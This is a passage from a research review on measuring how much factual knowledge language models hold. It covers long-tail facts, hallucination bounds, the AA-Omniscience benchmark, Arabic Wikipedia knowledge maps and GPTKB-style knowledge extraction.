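Most facts in a large field belong to the *long tail*, meaning that training text rarely mentions them. Two studies from 2023, which Li summarises, showed early on that models do badly on such facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, even when looking up the answer worked.

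In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the public training text of the OLMo 2 models for the exact names of people, places and other entities, and counted the mentions. They tested the models on frequently mentioned entities and on entities whose names appeared exactly once, using questions with four possible answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 87% on the frequent entities and 54% on those mentioned once. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 92% and 68%, respectively.

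Random guessing would score 25%. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random, the scores for entities mentioned once imply that the smaller model knew about 38% of the answers and the larger one about 58%. These figures are surprisingly high, given the hundreds of exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, and a search for exact names misses mentions under another name or spelling. The results therefore show that frequency matters, but not that one mention is enough to teach a fact.

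Ye and colleagues counted how often texts mention an entity, which can differ greatly from how often they state a particular fact about it. In Li's results, for entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about the name but only 47% of questions about the founding year. For entities with articles in five or fewer editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts about a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened, so fame helps a model learn the name much more than the date.

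Li found a similar pattern among computer scientists. On average, models recognised 59% of those with at least 10,000 citations and 7% of those with fewer than 100. Citations and a related measure of academic standing together explained only about 35% of the variation. Researchers with widely used software tended to be recognised more often than their citations would predict, and those with common names less often. Li suggests that models learn what many documents state clearly about an identifiable person, which fits the results, though Li did not count the documents.

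### Larger models know more rare facts

Li mainly wanted to measure how factual knowledge grows with model size. The "probes" in the title are test questions, not hidden-state probes. Li sorted the 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Li discarded candidate questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. A later check for ambiguous questions left 1,311 for scoring.

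Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line

accuracy = α log₁₀ N + β

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, so doubling a model adds about 4.8 points whether it starts at 1 billion parameters or 500 billion. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

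The straight line is partly a result of the design. The models on the ladder are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and every tier has equal weight, so each tenfold increase in size lets a model answer a similar number of new questions. The figure of 15.9 points is therefore a poor guide to how fast coverage of contract law would grow. Discarding questions that larger models missed also strengthens the link with size. However, the link has some independent support from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li did not write, on which the published scores of ten open models gave an R² of 0.90.

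Li also used the line in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose makers do not disclose it. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of 100 billion parameters it runs from about 31 billion to 320 billion. Models of the same size can evidently differ a good deal in how many questions they answer correctly.

Some of that difference comes from abstention, because Li gives no credit for declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. But Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%, so the newer model may have known just as much.

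Models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Li looked for a similar trend in factual knowledge among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found a gain of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times larger each year. The data cannot exclude a gain of that size, but they do rule out anything like the pace on GPQA Diamond.

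Li's explanation is that better training can teach a general method that works on many problems, but no method can produce a founding year, which takes up the same 9 bits in any model. This assumes that models already store facts about as compactly as they can. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest otherwise for rare facts, since marking the useful passages made storage ten times more efficient in one case. Developers may therefore be able to improve coverage without adding parameters.

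### What facts seen once reveal about errors

A missing fact need not lead to a false answer, because a model could say that it does not know. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed why a model that has only learned to imitate its training text will tend to produce falsehoods instead. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from a rule. An invented example shows the steps:

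1. Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, give a fact that appears only once.
2. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, takes this 20% as the chance that the next statement from the same source will give a birthday missing from the training set. Facts that appear once were nearly left out, so a large number of them suggests that many others were left out. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but training sets are very large.)
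3. A model that matches its source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. If it only ever repeated the training set, it would produce those birthdays too often, since they make up only about 80% of what the source contains.
4. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. Each missing person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

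The once-seen facts are only a way to estimate how much is missing. The model might get both obscure birthdays right and still get other people's wrong at this rate.

For a training set of n documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ seen-once share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The error rate, also called the hallucination rate, is the share of generated statements that are false. Other researchers define "hallucination rate" differently. Calibration here means how closely the probability a model assigns to groups of statements matches how often those statements occur in the source. It does not refer to the confidence a model expresses in its answers.

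The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and at most one fact per document, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to produce more errors. The argument depends more heavily on two other assumptions, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. This problem can be removed by a further assumption about how probable the facts are.

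*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that answer questions and can abstain. It treats a model as a judge of possible answers, which accepts an answer if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If nothing distinguishes true answers from false ones, the judge will make mistakes, and the model's own error rate must be at least about twice the judge's, less some small corrections. For arbitrary facts this leads to

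error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

again with at least 99% probability. Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question is m, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with no miscalibration would give false answers at least 19% of the time.

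A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that answers from a fixed list and otherwise abstains. But both are poorly calibrated, with a large δ, because they no longer match the training text. The first stage of training tends to push δ towards zero, since any such mismatch leaves room to improve the model's predictions. Later training can be aimed at something other than prediction, so it can teach the model to abstain where it would have guessed, which reduces errors but leaves coverage unchanged. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

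Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing details such as an actor, a director and a year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. In further experiments, including some on fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and reduced false output by up to 40%. These results support the theory's main trade-off, though film records are much tidier than the text that large models learn from.

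The argument does not cover every invented answer. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a book or article usually appears in several places, so their theorem does not explain why a model would invent one. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

### Facts that come after the training text

A model's *training cutoff* is the date on which its training text ends. The domain fact set keeps growing after that date, while the model's parametric knowledge stays the same. Existing facts can also change. Roku, a maker of streaming devices, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019. A model whose training text ended before the move would still name Los Gatos, which was correct only until then.

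Ye and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on events after 25 March 2025, which they took as its cutoff. With four options per question, the models scored between 33% and 44%, and the largest did about 10 points better than the smallest. The events couldn't have been in any model's training data, so the larger model was probably better at picking plausible options. The same skill may have raised its score on entities mentioned once, in which case the estimate that it knew 58% of those answers is too high. The post-cutoff scores probably underestimate how well the models guess, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer without seeing the options.

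Coverage probably also thins out before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. In Li's data, models correctly answered an average of 40% of questions about entities founded between 1900 and 1950, but only 26% of those about entities founded since 2000. Li also describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. More had probably been written about the contest by the time developers collected the newer model's training text, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that this caused the improvement.

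## How much of a domain do current models know?

Few fields have a complete list of facts, so researchers usually estimate how much of a field a model knows by testing it on a sample. The estimate will be too high if the sample leaves out obscure facts, and too low if the grader rejects correct answers.

### Drawing a sample of facts

The simplest way to get a sample would be to have a language model write one. Li had GPT-5 write part of the set of 1,400 questions, using prompts that asked for facts at several levels of obscurity and rotated through regions and subjects. Whatever difficulty the prompt requested, about 82% of the questions fell in the two easiest of the seven tiers. Li concludes that a model cannot reliably write questions beyond the limits of its own knowledge. That is probably only part of the reason. The two smallest models on Li's ladder could already answer the questions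 in those tiers, so GPT-5 must have learned many harder facts that it did not use.

A list written by the model under test would be even less useful, because the model would know nearly everything on it, however little it knew about the field. Lists from different models would also differ. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), cited by Aijaz and colleagues, found little overlap in the topics models write about when they choose their own.

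Researchers therefore take the facts from a source outside the model. Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and institutions, and 345 from computer scientists' publication records. Aijaz and colleagues used a model, GLM-5.2, to word their questions, but they required each question to be based on a sentence from an Arabic Wikipedia article and left GLM-5.2 out of the test. Any such source has gaps, so questions from Arabic Wikipedia can only measure knowledge of the parts of Arab culture that its editors have written about.

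Most facts in a large source are obscure, so a simple random sample contains very few famous ones. To get enough of both, researchers divide the source into groups, called *strata*, and sample from every group. Li grouped the Wikidata entries by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, and the scientists by how often others cite them. Aijaz and colleagues grouped by the combination of 13 subject areas and ten bands of page views.

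The questions also need to be hard to answer by luck or reasoning. Li removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on years. For each scientist, the model had to name both the research field and a piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, so it got no credit for just guessing "operating systems".

### Coverage by fact and coverage by question

Even with a perfect sample, one must still choose what to average over, such as facts or users' questions. The table describes an invented field of 100,000 facts. Its last two columns show what share of users' questions falls in each of the three groups, and what share of all their questions is about facts the model knows.

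| Group | Facts | Share known | Facts known | Share of users' questions | Questions on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 70% | 63% |
| Middling | 9,000 | 40% | 3,600 | 20% | 8% |
| Obscure | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Whole field | 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 | 100% | 71.5% |

The model's coverage of the field is 9%, yet it knows the answer to 71.5% of the questions that users put to it. Both figures average the same three shares, 90%, 40% and 5%, with different weights:

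coverage by fact = sum over groups of (share of all facts × share known)

coverage by question = sum over groups of (share of all questions × share known)

Coverage by question therefore depends on who is asking. If 10% of a specialist's questions concern famous facts, 20% middling ones and 70% obscure ones, the same model knows the answers to only 20.5% of the questions. This calculation assumes that users spread their questions evenly within each group. If they ask more about the better-known facts within a group, coverage by question will be higher.

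The weights also affect how researchers should draw the sample. If they test 100 facts from each of the three groups, the plain average of the results is 45%, which is neither coverage by fact nor coverage by question, so they must weight the groups before averaging. A random draw of 300 facts from the whole field would include only about three famous ones, far too few to estimate coverage by question, since most questions concern famous facts. For coverage by fact, the random draw is slightly more precise, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points against 2.0, because it includes more of the obscure facts that make up most of the field.

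### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, chose domains where work depends on precise facts and people increasingly use language models. Together, these domains account for 44% of wages in the United States.

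GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then filtered and revised them. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, meaning how far a party is liable for the consequences of a breach. Many cases do, so the revised version asked for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The process also removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, since a programmer could know the language perfectly without knowing that.

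Models answer without search or documents. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its marks agreed with human marking more closely than those of three other models.

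With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are false. The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it as much as a correct answer raises it, and an abstention scores zero.

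When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table gives the published accuracy and hallucination rate for four models. The other two columns are calculated from these figures, so they are approximate.

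| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index because it guessed much more often. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows. Accuracy is a better measure, though it misses some facts that a cautious model knows but does not state.

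No model had the highest index in all six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. A lawyer choosing a model would therefore learn more from the law score than from the overall ranking. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, and that GPT-5's wording may favor models from the same family.

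Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. On its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. The difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

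Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When it did not answer correctly, it nearly always abstained or gave a partly correct answer. LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%, though it is too small to hold many of these facts. A model with a low hallucination rate rarely guesses, but its coverage can still be very low.

### Accuracy on hard questions is not coverage

Jackson and colleagues tested every candidate question on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, so Fable 5.2's 79% should not be read as the share of these professional fields that it knows. Such a filter can push a model's accuracy far below its coverage of a field. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions drawn evenly from a field, so its coverage is 60%. The testers discard 500 questions that other strong models answer correctly,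 including 480 that this model knows. It knows only 120 of the remaining 500, so its accuracy on the filtered set is 24%.

Filtering a question set can make accuracy understate coverage, but the choice of sources can have the opposite effect. Official documentation and well-known publications contain facts that professionals use, and training text probably repeats these facts more often than the rest of the field. Nobody can convert the score into coverage without knowing how strong each effect is. The score is still useful for comparing models, since they all face the same questions, but it may disadvantage the models used for filtering, because questions they get wrong are more likely to be kept.

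Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable either, as Artificial Analysis warns. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, the company removed questions that models had largely mastered and 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous ones. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. Changes in grading alone can affect scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly after it improved the grading of several benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience.

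The best accuracy was 39% when the original version launched and is 79% on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis points out that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the rise. Leading models almost certainly know more of this material than they did in November 2025, but the 40-point difference between versions does not measure how much more.

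### Nearly 800,000 facts from Arabic Wikipedia

Aijaz and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage, because they did not select facts for difficulty. Each of their 791,060 facts had one question in Arabic and one in English, written separately rather than translated. They tested five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters and used the eight-answer method to classify each fact as known, weak or unknown for each model.

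The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Every model knew only a small minority of the facts in each language. Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9% in Arabic, about twice as many as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and 17.0% in English, 1.7 times as many. At least 80% of the facts were still unknown to the larger model in both languages.

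Longer reasoning added little. On a subset of about 150,000 facts, raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the average reasoning length from 73 tokens to 1,420. In Arabic, the share of known facts rose from 11.5% to 16.1%, mostly between the lowest and medium settings. In English, the highest setting did slightly worse than the medium one. The results at the highest setting are probably too favourable, because Aijaz and colleagues excluded about 16% of the questions, mostly because the model ran out of space before answering.

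Popularity made surprisingly little difference. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell only from 91% in the least-viewed tenth of the facts to 82% in the most-viewed tenth. Even in that top tenth, each model's unknown share was at least 58%. This may be partly because even a famous singer's article includes minor details that few readers look for. The most-viewed facts in this collection are therefore much less familiar than the famous facts in the invented field above, and weighting facts by page views would raise coverage much less here.

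The grader somewhat understates the models' accuracy because it can still reject a correct answer whose spelling is not on its list. Aijaz and colleagues had other language models re-mark, by meaning, at least 1,000 answers from each of four of the five models. After adjusting for how common each label was, they estimated that the original grader had marked between 4.6% and 13.4% of answers wrongly. Most of the errors were correct answers it had rejected.

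For Gemma-4-12B, the grader wrongly rejected 4.5% of answers and wrongly accepted 1.3%. Correcting both errors would raise the model's share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points, a large change given that the share was 8.5% in Arabic and 12.0% in English. For gpt-oss-120B, the same correction would add about 8 points. The figures for unknown facts are therefore best read as upper limits, though correcting errors of this size would still leave most of the collection unknown to every model.

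Mistakes in the answer key seem to be a smaller problem. Aijaz and colleagues checked 1,500 of the accepted answers against their supporting Wikipedia sentences and found no contradictions. In 12.1% of cases, the sentence alone did not fully settle the answer.

All five models were open and comparatively small, so the results do not show what the largest commercial models know about Arab culture. The results also may not carry over to fields that training text covers better.

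### One answer instead of eight

Maps of this kind take a lot of computing. All the experiments together took about 9,950 hours on H100 chips, a type of Nvidia processor used for AI. Aijaz and colleagues therefore tested how closely labels based on fewer answers match those based on all eight.

A single answer identifies unknown facts well. When it was wrong, the label based on eight answers was "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Calling every fact unknown would be right 71% to 88% of the time, and the single answer improved on this baseline by 8 to 20 percentage points.

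At least 98.9% of the facts labeled unknown using eight answers get the same label using only one. Much of this agreement follows from the definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if at least seven of its eight usable answers are wrong. The figure is also slightly inflated because the single answer is one of the eight used to set the label.

For facts labeled known or weak, one answer reproduced the label only 57–79% of the time. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can never produce the label "weak". Using two answers raised agreement to 75–87%, and using four raised it to 88–94%.

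Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest asking every question once, then repeating only the questions that the model answers correctly the first time. For Gemma-4-12B, this would reduce the time needed for a full map from about 39 hours on an eight-chip machine to about 7. For models that reason by default, the time would fall only two- to threefold, because more of their facts need to be tested again. Replacing the first answer with a hidden-state probe might reduce Gemma's time to about 3 hours, if the probe works as well on the full collection as it did on a balanced sample.

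The shortcut helps researchers who already have an answer key. A user without one cannot tell whether a model's single answer is right, so they cannot use it to label the fact.

### Do different models lack the same facts?

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz and colleagues find that models from different families overlap more in the facts they don't know than in the facts they know. They compare pairs of models by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one, which ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

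However, large sets overlap heavily even by chance. If two models each lack 80% of a field's facts and their gaps are unrelated, both will lack 64% of the facts and 96% will be missing from at least one, for an overlap of 64/96, or 0.67. If two models each know 10% of the facts and their knowledge is unrelated, both will know 1% and 19% will be known by at least one, for an overlap of only 0.05.

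Aijaz and colleagues calculated this baseline for every pair. The overlap between unknown sets was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap between known sets was 5 to 12 times. Relative to chance, then, the models share their knowledge more strongly than their ignorance. The contrast in the title holds only for the raw overlaps, and it comes largely from the sizes of the sets. Suppose two models each know 10 of 100 facts and have 5 in common. The same 5 shared facts give an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, between the known sets and 85/95, or 0.89, between the unknown sets.

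Knowledge is still partly private to each model. When Aijaz and colleagues tested one model twice, the sets of facts it knew in each round had an overlap of 0.87, and the sets it didn't know had an overlap of 0.98. The overlap of known facts between different models is well below 0.87, so chance variation in the answers cannot explain why the models know different facts. They probably learned different parts of the material that appears only occasionally in training text.

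Within the Gemma family, the two models' known sets overlap by 0.40 in Arabic and 0.50 in English. The larger model, Gemma-4-31B, knows so many more facts that the overlap would be only about 0.50 and 0.59 even if it knew every fact the smaller one knows. The published shares imply that it knows about 85% of the facts the smaller model knows in Arabic and about 90% in English. 98% of the facts unknown to the larger model are also unknown to the smaller one.

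Aijaz and colleagues suspect that the shared gaps reflect material missing from the web text that developers commonly use for training, though they did not examine that text. Some of the overlap may come from the test, because all five models faced the same questions and the same list of accepted answers. If the list lacked one spelling, a fact could look unknown to every model. The check of 1,500 accepted answers would not catch such omissions, because it was only for wrong entries.

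### Asking a second model

When one model did not know one of these Arabic facts, a given model from another family also did not know it 76% to 99% of the time. Asking a second model therefore seldom helps someone who doubts the first model's answer. However, researchers can use an existing map to predict a new model's gaps before testing it. The prediction beats calling every fact unknown by 4 to 22 percentage points.

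A second model adds some knowledge. Suppose two models each know 15% of a field. Aijaz and colleagues found overlaps between known sets ranging from 0.16 to 0.61. At the lowest overlap, the two models would together know about 26% of the field, and at the highest, about 19%. The second model would therefore add between 4% and 11% of the field, and at least 74% would remain unknown to both. The user would also have to work out which model to believe whenever their answers differed. A smaller model from the same family would add even less, because it lacks nearly everything the larger one lacks.

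When two models disagree, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but models that agree may have made the same mistake. Li found that models with shared weights or a common training history tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, often enough that the pattern can help identify related models. Agreement between two versions of one company's model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. For an obscure fact, a document that states the answer is a much better check than either kind of agreement.

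## How much of what a model asserts is true of the domain?

Precision is the share of a model's assertions that are true. To measure it, researchers have to collect those assertions and check them. Asking a model to describe its own knowledge doesn't work. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked how many individual people it knew, replied that it did not "know" any. Yet a database built by questioning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, contains entries for about 1.2 million people.

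### Questioning a model about everything it mentions

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, introduced the method behind such databases, GPTKB. It has four steps:

1. Choose a starting entity and ask the model for everything it knows about it. The model answers in *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT).
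2. Ask the model which of the objects are named entities, as opposed to dates, numbers or descriptions.
3. Ask about each new entity in the same way, working outwards layer by layer.
4. Stop at a set depth, in this case ten layers.

Researchers queried GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities, starting from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. The model returned facts about 2.9 million of them, for a total of 101 million triples. The project cost about $3,500.

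Ten layers was an arbitrary limit. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the questioning would end by itself if limited to one topic. On ancient Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new entities after about three hours and roughly 1,670 entities. Three of the six models they tried were still producing new ones after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had named about 440,000, including Iraq's central bank, which is off topic because it dates from 1947. Another model, Teuken 7B, kept adding a syllable to the name of a Babylonian king and treating each result as a new entity. For models like these, M has no definite size, and its precision may depend on when the researchers stop.

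M also changes from run to run. Ten identical runs on Babylon produced similar numbers of entities, but on average only a third of the names in any two runs appeared in both. Some of the mismatches are different names for one thing, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that merges such names during the questioning. In the paper's Babylon runs, the tool reduced an average of 1,195 names to 662 entities, but only about 78% of the merges checked across all topics were correct.

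### How many of the triples are true

To check GPTKB, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples and searched the web for the subject and object of each. A second model then judged each triple against the top five results. It rated 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, and the judge rated 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were true and 14% were false.

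Some apparent errors may come from ambiguous names. A triple about "Munich" could concern the city or the film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a newer version of GPTKB that attaches a description to every entity. Human checkers found 94.5% of 200 triples true, and an automatic judge found 92.8% of 1,000 true. When the automatic judge could not see the descriptions, the share it found true fell to 80.0%.

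Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from the GPT-4.1 database that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the model gave the wrong object, often one closely related to the correct one. For example, it named William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th.

Accuracy varied modestly by subject, from 67.5% true for sports to 75.7% for locations. Politics had the largest false share, 27.3%, which Ghosh and colleagues link to polarised political discourse. A simpler explanation is a small sample, since 8 true and 3 false triples would give exactly the politics percentages.

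### What the undecided claims do to precision

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples, because most of what people read from models is prose. The models wrote without search, and the links in each article supplied subjects for later articles until the model had written a set number. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

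They then took a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with evidence found by searching for the subject's name. Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. On average, it supported 68.4% of the claims about them, contradicted 1.2%, and left 30.5% undecided. If x is the share of undecided claims that are true, then

precision = 68.4% + x × 30.5%

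Precision is therefore 68.4% if every undecided claim is false, about 84% if half are true, and about 99% if all are true. The same calculation gives a range for each of the triple collections, counting "plausible" and "implausible" as undecided:

| Collection | True (lowest precision) | Undecided | False | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, from GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 62% | 7% | 93% |
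| GPTKB v1.5, from GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, checked by people | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 98% |
| LLMpedia, GPT-5-mini articles on subjects in Wikipedia | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% | 98.9% |

The range for GPT-4o-mini contains the range for GPT-4.1, so these figures alone cannot show that GPT-4.1's assertions are more often true. Saeed and Razniewski contrast their 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But 68.4% is the lowest value their evidence allows, so the gap could be much smaller or not exist.

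They also report a precision of 97.1%, which excludes undecided claims. Applying that figure to all claims means assuming that undecided claims are true about as often as decided ones, which is probably too generous. The judge could mark a claim false only if a source contradicted it. If a model invents a minor prize for a real chemist, hardly any source will say that the chemist never won it, so the claim will count as undecided.

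Some undecided claims are true, however. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, shows the checks for an article on a computational linguistics conference. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six undecided, and other web sources supported five of those six. This is a single article, chosen to demonstrate the site.

The undecided share grows with distance from the starting article. One link away, 94.0% of the claims were true, compared with only 56.0% six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence does not cover everything it knows. But the figures would be much the same if the model invented more details about subjects that few people write about. The companion paper acknowledges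 that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

The 68.4% figure also leaves out the 433 subjects that have no Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski found usable evidence for 311 of these on selected websites, such as those of other encyclopedias, governments and academic publishers. This evidence supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. If all the claims in the articles on the other 122 subjects count as undecided, precision across the whole sample of 1,000 is between 57% and 99%.

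Even these limits depend on the judge being right. A person who reviewed 33 of the claims the judge had marked as supported by Wikipedia agreed with 29. If the same proportion of all such verdicts is wrong, the lower limit for subjects in Wikipedia falls from 68.4% to about 60%. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's mistakes largely cancel out, but they tested this on equal numbers of each verdict. In the real sample, supported claims outnumber undecided ones by more than two to one, so mistakes about supported claims matter more.

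### Models bring up different topics

All three models started their encyclopedias from Vannevar Bush. Only 7.3% of all the subjects in the first 120,000 articles from each model appeared in all three sets. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in what the models know.

Much of it may come from the method instead. A model's early choice of links affects which subjects it reaches later, and each set stops at 120,000, so a model may know a lot about a subject it never reached. As a rough comparison, two runs of one model in Giordano and Razniewski's Babylon experiment shared about 33% of their entity names on average, and the figure fell only to 27% when they varied the model. A second GPT-5-mini encyclopedia, grown from a different starting article, would show how much overlap to expect when the model stays the same. The 7.3% also concerns the topics that models bring up,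 and their gaps overlap far more when they all answer the same questions.

### Estimating what a model has not yet said

However long researchers question a model, it might produce more true facts if they continued. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet caught. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes a naturalist who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − …) gives 75, the number of new species he could expect to catch in another two years. As in the Good–Turing estimate, the number of species caught once contributes most to the estimate.

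Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, using a method they called KnowSum. They asked models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems. They discarded names they could not find in reference sources, merged different names for the same theorem, and then counted how often each theorem came up.

Suppose, in a much smaller example, that a model gives 12 valid answers. They name eight different theorems: five of them once, two twice and one three times. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of theorems named once, twice and three times, and let t be the amount of further questioning as a multiple of what is already done. The basic estimate is

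new theorems = t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

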